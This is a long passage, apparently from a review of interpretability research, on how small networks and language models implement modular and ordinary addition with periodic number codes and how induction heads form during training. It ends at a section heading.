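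To test the formula, Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With three circles, this network got 91% of sums right, while the clock network got all of them right.

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports a fairly sharp transition from pizza to clock as the strength of attention increases. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings by a strict criterion, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves that the paper does not explain.

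Huang and Li describe an attempt by McCracken and colleagues (2025) to unify these accounts by proposing that the networks implement an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 modulo 3 and 4 modulo 5. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a neuron with frequency k responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Each frequency narrows down the candidates, and a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough. Five frequencies is close to the natural logarithm of 113, which is 4.7, but this is a weak test because the constant of proportionality is unspecified. The account describes clock and pizza networks at a more abstract level, but they still combine a and b differently.

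### Other groups

The algorithm extends from addition to any finite group, such as the 120 permutations of five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks represent a and b as matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) from an irreducible representation ρ, multiply them, and score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c is the product of a and b. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is twice the cosine in the original formula.

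They reported that networks consistently learned this algorithm, but that which representations a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Morwani and colleagues later proved a version of the maximum-margin theorem for groups, in which each neuron belongs to one representation. For permutations of up to five objects, the theorem predicts that every nontrivial representation appears. As with the frequencies, the theory matches trained networks better on individual neurons than on the full set of representations.

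Stander and colleagues disputed the algorithm itself in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations of five and six objects and concluded that the networks use cosets, shifted copies of a subgroup. For example, one coset contains all permutations that send the fifth object to third place. Power and colleagues had already seen permutations cluster by coset in a network's output weights.

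Much of the original evidence fits both explanations. In this example, a function that depends only on the coset is a constant plus a combination of entries of a single four-dimensional representation, so a neuron that tracks cosets also looks concentrated in the representation basis. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu and colleagues argued that both descriptions were incomplete. They applied a stricter test than explained variance by turning their own, more detailed description into a proof about each network's accuracy. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

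### The learning rule and the size of the circuit

The learning rule, like the architecture, affects the solution. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks for p = 31 with learning rules that differed in how they computed each neuron's learning signal and turned it into weight updates. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm, but the number of neurons that carried it out varied greatly.

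With backpropagation and Adam, a standard optimizer, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were effectively in use. Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron received a signal of the same size, without changing its direction, raised the number to 254 and lowered test accuracy slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, rescaling raised the number from 332 to 2,046. Without rescaling, the network used nearly all its neurons when it first fitted the training data, then lost many of them during the delay before generalization. A neuron falls out of use when its gradient is too weak to offset weight decay, much as a small amplitude dies out in the equation above.

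The smaller circuits adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using previously unused neurons, and the larger ones were more robust to the deletion of neurons. So a researcher could not tell from the algorithm alone how many neurons to look for, or how much damage removing a few of them would cause.

### Does grokking happen in pretraining?

*Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, an article from Google, raises the question of whether larger models also generalize suddenly after longer training. Grokking in the original sense is hard to define for language-model pretraining because the data is repeated far less than in these experiments. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer on the same 3,800 or so pairs 40,000 times, while a language model is typically trained on most of its text once or a few times. The loss on new text already measures generalization,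 because the model has had no opportunity to memorize that text. Pretraining therefore can't include a long period of perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy over the corpus as a whole.

The small experiments also support this conclusion. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, there was no gap between training and test loss, but both still dropped sharply partway through training. A language model could therefore acquire an ability abruptly without grokking. Grokking could still occur on parts of the data that recur often and resemble a closed table, such as sums of small numbers. A model might first memorize the common cases and later learn a rule that also covers the rare ones.

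In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Li, Fan and Zhou looked for delayed generalization using checkpoints from a single pass over the training data of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They reported that performance on mathematics, code and knowledge benchmarks kept improving after the loss on training samples had levelled off, and that different kinds of data reached this stage at different times. Meanwhile, the routes that training samples took through the model's experts became simpler and more alike, which they interpreted as a change from memorization to shared rules.

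This use of "grokking" is looser than the one in modular addition. The benchmarks are not held-out samples of the same texts, and the model kept receiving new text while its scores improved, so it may have learned more from that text. In modular addition, the network improves on the test pairs without seeing any new examples. A closer equivalent would be to choose a narrow task within the training data, record which cases the model has seen and how often, and check whether accuracy on unseen cases rises long after accuracy on seen ones. An intervention would then have to show that a general mechanism had replaced the memorized answers.

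## How large language models add numbers

A network can solve modular addition with angles alone because the answers wrap around. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a network must also distinguish sums such as 95 and 195, which end in the same two digits. A language model could still reuse part of the clock algorithm. A circle on which numbers repeat every ten steps gives the last digit of a sum, and a rough estimate of the sum's size determines the other digits. For example, if the last digit is 5 and the estimate puts the sum within 4 of 92, the sum must be 95.

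Researchers have found periodic number codes in many pretrained models, and several experiments show that models use them. Researchers disagree about whether the models combine these codes the way the small networks do.

### Size and remainders in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, to add two numbers, each up to 260. It got 99.7% of new sums right. Every number up to 520 is a single token in this model, so the researchers could multiply any layer's output by the unembedding matrix to see which answers it made more likely. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while most MLP layers gave higher scores to numbers near the answer, 108.

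Across the test set, waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out in the scores from both attention and MLP layers. The MLP layers also produced strong waves with long periods, which change slowly along the number line and so indicate a number's approximate size. Zhou and colleagues removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods up to about 10) from the outputs of these layers. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

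| Outputs changed | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves from the MLP layers, the model often missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves from attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate size and attention mainly computes remainders. Attention's role is less clear-cut, because removing short waves lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points when done only in attention, 2 when done only in the MLP layers, and 73 when done in both. The MLP layers can apparently supply much of the remainder information when attention does not.

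The periodic code came from pretraining. GPT-2-XL trained from random weights on addition alone reached 94.4% accuracy, but it showed no strong short-period components, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it was given the pretrained model's number embeddings and these were kept frozen. Pretraining on ordinary text, whose statistics can produce such codes, had apparently given the model a representation of numbers that made addition much easier to learn.

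Fine-tuning could still have created the rest of the mechanism, so Zhou and colleagues also examined GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning, giving each model four worked examples in the prompt. They found similar periods. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors, as expected if the model gets the last digit right but the overall size of the answer wrong.

### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made the stronger claim that language models add with the clock algorithm itself. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In all three, they approximated the activation at the token for a number a as

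h_a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix that they fitted by linear regression. One coordinate grows steadily with a while the others go round in circles, so they call the shape a generalized helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted point for *a*, and measured the increase in the score of the answer that is correct for *a*. The table compares this increase with those from inserting the real activation and two other approximations of similar complexity.

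| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything. For multiplication and division, principal components did better than the helix, which suggests the activations contain information about numbers that the helix does not capture.

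Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J's 28 layers, copy the codes for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the code for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that code into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark inferred these roles by replacing components' outputs with fitted helices and measuring how much of the components' effect remained. In this account, attention mostly moves information, whereas in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL it seemed to compute remainders.

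The toy network's scoring formula helps explain why several periods are useful. Suppose that each candidate answer gets the sum of four cosines, one for each period, and that it differs from the right answer by d:

score(d) = cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100).

| Error d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 1.12 | 1.49 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 3.31 | 4 |

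The short periods give near misses much lower scores than the right answer. An answer that is off by 100 ties with the right one, so the straight-line coordinate has to exclude it. Of the remaining wrong answers, those off by 10 score highest. Equal weights are a simplification, but the calculation predicts GPT-J's most common mistake. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high.

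A failure to carry could also produce answers that are 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, so they looked for the fault in the step that turns the code into an answer. They also tested whether a model could add without the circles. A straight line fitted the number activations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

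The main gap in the account is how the models compute the code for a + b from the codes for a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the computation. Finding a helix for a + b does not confirm this, because a model that looked up the answer in a table might store it in the same number code, and the pizza algorithm could also produce it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a + b accounted for less of the effect than in the other two models, perhaps because its gated MLP layers allow other methods.

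### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced individual sums through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a network related to the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's MLP layers, so that its latents represent steps in a computation. They then measured how strongly each active latent influenced later latents and the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths.

The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. In the first, which estimates the size of the sum, latents for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" activate others for "a sum near 92". In the second, which determines the last digit, a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates others for "a sum ending in 5". Together they give 95, because the neighbouring numbers that end in 5, 85 and 105, are further from 92. Neither path has a step that corresponds to carrying the 1, but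 when the researchers prompted the model to explain how it got its answer, its output described the schoolbook method with a carry.

The latents for pairs of digits solve a problem that any single layer of this kind faces. If a latent receives separate information about a and b, its input before the nonlinear function has the form f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + constant. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

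A latent that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5". The model can instead detect particular pairs first and combine them in a later layer. Gromov's explicit weights for modular addition avoid the same problem by summing many neurons.

When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the size path stayed mostly intact and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The final 8 would fit 9 + 9 = 18, but suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The experiment supports the separation of the two paths better than it supports any exact rule for the last digit.

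The latent for 6 and 9 also works outside written sums. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this latent with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

### Rules or waves

This lookup step is more like a table of memorized facts than a clock. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. They studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and focused on Llama 3 8B.

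For each arithmetic operation, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of Llama 3 8B were enough to reproduce most of its performance. One neuron used in 226 − 68, for example, is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues compared the neurons with a list of rules like this, including "the first number is even", and matched 91% of the neurons to at least one. Deleting all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

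More rule neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But together, these neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules accumulated gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

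Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one part of this larger mechanism. The two descriptions overlap more than their names suggest. Consider a neuron that computes

ReLU(cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) − 0.9).

Suppose a neuron is active only when a cosine of the sum, with a period of 10 and a peak at 5, exceeds a threshold between 0.81 and 1. The neuron is then active only when the sum ends in 5, because the cosine is at most 0.81 for every other last digit. One researcher could describe the neuron as following a rule about last digits, and another could describe it as following a wave with a period of 10. Under both descriptions, deleting the neuron would impair the model's answers only when the sum ends in 5, so experiments on neurons that respond to the finished sum cannot decide between them.

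The layers that build the sum are a better place to look. If they contain a lookup table, deleting a few neurons should cause errors on particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, and leave other pairs unaffected. Neurons that carry out a clock algorithm each respond to many pairs, so deleting a few should weaken performance more evenly across all pairs. Researchers could also fit each description to the neurons on some sums, then use it in place of those neurons on other sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark did part of this. The waves they fitted to GPT-J's important neurons gave about 75% of the real neurons' performance, and some of the remainder could come from rules that are not periodic.

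The citation experiment is evidence that Claude uses a lookup table for the last digit, but it is not decisive. Sparse dictionaries tend to split a smooth code into many latents, so a calculation with waves could look like a table in this analysis.

### Similar spectra, different abilities

Much of the case for a clock began with peaks in Fourier spectra. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that these peaks are weak evidence by themselves. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in the number embeddings of transformers, recurrent networks and older word embedding models, and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

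Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its embedding, to test whether the embedding separates numbers by their remainders. Probe scores run from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect classification). They trained most of the models themselves, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. All the models in the table had clear peaks.

| Model and training text | Score for the last digit |
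|---|---|
| Transformer, normal text | 85 |
| Transformer, numbers exchanged between passages | 29 |
| Transformer, each number replaced by a random one | About 0 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network), normal text | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network), normal text | About 0 |
| word2vec, normal text | 29 |

The random replacements followed the overall frequencies of numbers in the text. Those frequencies are enough to produce the peaks, but a usable code also requires information about which words and numbers occur together. Architecture matters too. The LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer, and adding residual connections improved the LSTM's probe scores.

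Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at period T is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to succeed. A simple case of their construction represents each number from 0 to 99 by the sum of its digits. The average digit sum for numbers ending in r is r + 4.5, so the ten averages differ and the spectrum has a peak at period 10. But numbers with different last digits, such as 3, 12, 21 and 30, can share a representation, so no classifier could get more than 19% of the last digits right. Representing each number by its last digit alone allows perfect classification but gives a peak of exactly the same height, because the height depends only on the differences between the averages and not on the spread around them.

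This result weakens arguments that rely only on spectra, but not the experiments in which researchers removed waves from GPT-2-XL or inserted a helix into GPT-J. Larger pretrained models also pass the probe test almost perfectly.

In models trained only on addition, the tokenizer largely decided whether the code appeared. Fu and colleagues used a tokenizer that stores up to three digits in one token. For 123,700 + 456,600, the last token of the answer comes from 700 + 600 = 1,300, which leaves 300 and a carry. Each output token follows the rule

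cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000,

so the model has to do modular addition after all. With numbers of up to nine digits, all the runs learned periodic codes and had almost perfect probe scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around, and the codes varied with the optimizer and the random start. One run grokked, while another with the same optimizer never generalized.

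This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2-XL did not develop strong short waves when it learned single-token sums from scratch. GPT-J and the other models probably learned their periodic codes from text or from longer sums. During pretraining on text, the peaks and the probe scores rose together smoothly, without the sudden change seen in grokking.

Changing the number base also changed the periods. Training on numbers in base 15 produced codes for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 not being a product of coprime factors, unlike 10, which is 2 times 5. That explanation is incomplete, since small networks learn orderly waves modulo 113, which is prime.

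### Mistakes with carries

In longer sums, a model that writes its answer from left to right has to work out each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. This difficulty does not show up in single-token sums. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit, with sums of three ten-digit numbers.

They define the carry potential at a digit as Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …, where r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after it, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, Φ is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. If the error has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

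Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With their fitted σ of 0.05, a carry potential of 1.51 is practically safe, but 1.02 gives a wrong carry about 34% of the time. The formula explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors.

Wen and colleagues also shifted final-layer activations from the typical state for a carry of 1 towards the state for a carry of 2. The output changed from 4 to 5, and a smaller shift was enough when the model had been close to the boundary. This is weak evidence for a separate carry code, because the same direction also distinguishes the outputs 4 and 5. In a more informative test, the researchers used probes to rebuild each digit from its column sum and carry. They got 96.0% of digits right when they took the column sum from a probe and used the true carry, but 90.5% when they took the carry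 from a probe and used the true column sum, so the probes recovered the carry less reliably.

Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on sums of two numbers, and all of them did poorly as the numbers got longer. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or mishandling a close carry, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. Together, these made up 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% for GPT-5. The close-carry errors were largely consistent with a model failing at each close carry independently with probability p, so its chance of getting all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, a model would get all the close carries right in a sum with 20 of them about 67% of the time.

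The account of noisy carries does not extend to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that it predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers worse than a constant error rate would. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A code with a period of 2 that survives when the rest of the digit is lost would explain this pattern. But Bolton and colleagues did not examine the model's activations, and the effect was absent in small Llama and Gemma models, which were also much less accurate.

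### Which part of the toy result carried over

Like the toy networks, language models represent numbers with periodic codes, and the interventions in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J show that they use these codes to add. The periods in a small network depend on its random starting weights, whereas the periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 in language models reflect decimal notation.

The evidence does not support the idea that language models add numbers with a single exact algorithm on a closed cycle. They also need an estimate of size, their methods differ with architecture and tokenizer, and they make systematic mistakes on sums that a clock with the right periods would solve. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does not use a twelve-month clock even for calendar arithmetic, which does wrap around.

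## Induction heads in small and large transformers

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Researchers at Anthropic first worked out its circuit in two-layer transformers without MLP layers, which are small enough for a person to read the mechanism from the weights. They then found heads with the same behaviour in models with billions of parameters. They proposed that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task by using its prompt, with no change to its weights. Later work supports much of the account of the circuit but has weakened the claim about in-context learning.

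### The two-step circuit

Suppose a text contains the token A and then B, and later A again. An induction head raises the score of B as the next token, using information from a head in an earlier layer:

1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. B's position now holds both B and the information that A came before it.
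2. At the second A, the induction head forms its query from the current token. Its keys come from the information about preceding tokens, so the query matches the key at B's position. The head copies B from there and raises its score.

The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore test for it with a random sequence of tokens that repeats once. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current token's earlier copy.

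A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this at any practical width. An attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and in the first layer the vector at B's position contains nothing about the token before it. The key is the same whether A or some other token came first. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, removed this obstacle with a "smeared key", which mixes each position's key with the key of the position before it:

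k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Training determines σ(α), a number between 0 and 1. When it is close to 0, the key at B's position is nearly A's key, while the value still comes from B. A single head can then match on A and copy B.

Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. A later head shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both circuits give a high prefix-matching score, so the score identifies a behaviour but not the circuit that produces it.

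### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. It stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same in small and large models.

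Induction heads formed in the same window of training. The loss curve also had a visible bump there, a short stretch where it fell more steeply than before. Most of the improvement was on repeated text. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

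One-layer models showed none of these changes. With smeared keys, however, they gained in-context learning, and two-layer models gained it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained small models. In the models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning by this measure came from induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for the large models correlational. They had not removed any heads from these models, and they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each, so changes that seemed simultaneous could have happened at different times. They also pointed out that models might learn to combine heads across layers in general during this window. Induction heads would then appear together with other useful circuits, and those circuits could account for part of the improvement. The smeared-key experiment doesn't exclude this in a large model,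 which has many more heads to combine.

A few heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding word when the same text appeared in English, French and German. Another matched lines built from the same template, such as a month and an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on correct positions. Both heads had high prefix-matching scores on random tokens. These examples suggest that the circuit can match similar items as well as identical ones, but they cannot show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

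### Markov chains

When a transformer trains on text, too much changes at once to tell why induction heads form so abruptly. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) replaces text with random sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each training sequence comes from a new chain, so the transformer has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

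The solution is a statistical version of the induction head. It attends to every position that comes after an earlier copy of the current symbol and averages the symbols it finds. In a chain of As and Bs, if A has been followed by B three times and by A once, the head gives B a probability of 3/4 after the next A. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate would be (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3, and the two estimates converge as the sequence gets longer.

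Training went through three stages. The transformer first gave every symbol the same probability. It then used each symbol's overall frequency in the sequence, and finally switched rapidly to frequencies that depend on the current symbol. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the second stage may delay the third, because a simple, partly right solution leaves less to gain from the correct one. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that their study assumes unlimited data and does not test whether a trained transformer works on chains from a different distribution.

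### Nineteen numbers

Two earlier theories simplify how an induction head forms. Reddy (2023) described an induction head with three adjustable numbers that set its attention scores directly, but chose this description by hand. Nichani and colleagues (2024) proved that a simplified two-layer transformer can learn to predict Markov chains if it is trained in stages. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a description like Reddy's from gradient descent on all the weights at once.

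Their task is a list of N pairs, each with an item and a label, and then one of the items again. The network has to output that item's label. The proof needs these simplifications:

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Two attention layers with one head each and a final linear layer; no MLP layers and no value matrices |
| Residual stream | Each layer places its output next to the earlier vector instead of adding the two |
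| Data | Items, labels and position codes are random vectors, with no preferred direction |
| Initialization | All weights start at zero |
| Training | Every step uses the average gradient over all possible data |

With vectors of D dimensions, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. The proof shows that 19 numbers describe all of them throughout training. Applying the same rotation E to every item leaves the data statistically the same, so the average gradient cannot change. The rotation also turns each block G of the gradient for the items into EGEᵀ, so G = EGEᵀ for every rotation E, which is possible only if G is a multiple of the identity matrix. Since the weights start at zero, the corresponding blocks of the weights remain multiples of the identity too, and each contributes a single number. The blocks for position codes can also contain a fixed matrix that links an item's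 code to its label's code. The first layer has 3 such numbers, the second has 12 and the output layer has 4.

Only three of the 19 became large in training, and together they form an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to its own item, like a previous-token head.
- β makes the repeated item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- γ sends the retrieved label to the output.

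Muşat and colleagues then trained only these three numbers and kept the other 16 at zero. The loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly sooner, so the head in this network can form without the other 16.

Predicting how long this takes required further assumptions. Only the three numbers can change, all input vectors are perpendicular and of length one, and the repeated item is always the last one in the list. A number counts as having emerged when it reaches 1/2. γ then always emerges first, after a time proportional to N, followed by β and finally α, both after a time proportional to N².

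This order follows from how weak the signals are at the start. An untrained attention layer returns a plain average of everything it can attend to, and the correct label makes up only about 1/(2N) of that average, so the gradient for γ is proportional to 1/N. The gradient for β is proportional to 1/N² because the first layer also returns an average, and the matching item makes up only about 1/(2N) of it. Once β and γ are in place, α has a strong gradient and grows quickly. As in the two-layer linear network, each part's gradient depends on the other parts, which produces a long wait and then a fast rise. Doubling the number of pairs should roughly quadruple the wait, and simulations by Muşat and colleagues matched this prediction.

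A more standard two-layer transformer, with random initial weights and outputs added to the residual stream, also learned the same simple weight pattern, apart from some noise. The structure of the solution therefore does not depend on all the simplifications, but the task was still an artificial recall task with 32 tokens.

### When induction heads appear in pretraining

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the wait on real text. They mostly trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context length C (the number of tokens per sequence). The number of updates before prefix-matching scores began to rise was about

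U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

An update processes B · C tokens, so the number of tokens is about 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38. The formula implies the following changes:

| Change | Updates needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 23% fewer | 55% more |
| Double the context length | 35% fewer | 30% more |

Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, which agrees with what Olsson and colleagues had seen.

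The constant is probably less general than the correlation suggests. Olsson and colleagues' models processed about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192. For that setup the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, far below the observed 2.5 to 5 billion. The formula leaves out the vocabulary and the learning-rate schedule. The small models in that study, for example, did not reach their full learning rate until 1.5 billion tokens.

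Longer contexts reduce the number of updates, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' theory a longer list makes the wait much longer. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with another recall task by noting that a longer context makes the right token harder to find but also provides more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs. Muşat and colleagues' theory includes only the difficulty of finding the token. Its network already trains on all possible data at every step, so extra tokens cannot improve the gradient, and it makes only one prediction per list, however long the list is. The quadratic law therefore describes how hard retrieval is and cannot by itself predict the timing in text.

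The recall task also guarantees that copying works, because the repeated item always has the same label as before. In text, "Mrs" may come before a different name the second time. Aoyama and colleagues varied two properties of their training data separately. Frequency is the share of positions where a token has already occurred with some other token after it. Reliability is the probability that the same token comes next again. They trained 60 models on different combinations and fitted a boundary between those that formed induction heads and those that did not:

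reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378

The boundary is a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, so rarer repeats must be more reliable for induction heads to form. The number of repeated pairs is not enough to predict the result. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first produced induction heads.

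The parts of the circuit also form in a different order in the theory and in real models. In the theory, attention from a label to its own item forms last, because it is useful only as part of the circuit. In a language model, the previous token helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats, so a previous-token head is useful from the start. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) used attention to the previous token as an early signal of induction heads. With constants fitted on five Pythia models, the method predicted when the heads would appear in six other models, with a median error of about 5%. The prediction used checkpoints from before the induction score began to rise, so in these models the previous-token head starts to form before the rest of the circuit is complete.

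### Which training samples matter

A sudden change could have a sudden cause, such as a batch of unusual documents. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for one in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much each training sample contributes to a chosen quantity, here the behaviour of an induction head. The most influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and meaningless strings.

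Retraining confirmed the estimates. When the researchers ignored the gradients of the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. When they duplicated these samples, the heads formed earlier. In both cases, the heads eventually reached similar scores, so these samples mainly changed how quickly the heads formed. Removing or adding the same number of random samples had little effect.

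The influential samples were spread evenly over training, with no cluster before the jump. In another run, the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples in the window where the heads form, and the heads continued to develop. This shows that the heads don't depend on a few special documents. It doesn't show that they can form without suitable data, because the remaining 5% would have contained ordinary repetition. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues would also predict a delay rather than a failure. If masking is treated as making the batch 20 times smaller, the heads should need about three times as many updates when it is applied throughout training.

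Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads build up steadily, and that the jump comes once the model has trained on enough tokens. This fits the solvable models, whose data also do not change during training. Chen and colleagues also found that in-context learning fell when they slowed the heads' formation and rose when they sped it up. But they measured in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues had, by comparing the loss on early and late tokens, and copying improves this measure directly.

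### Copying and learning from examples

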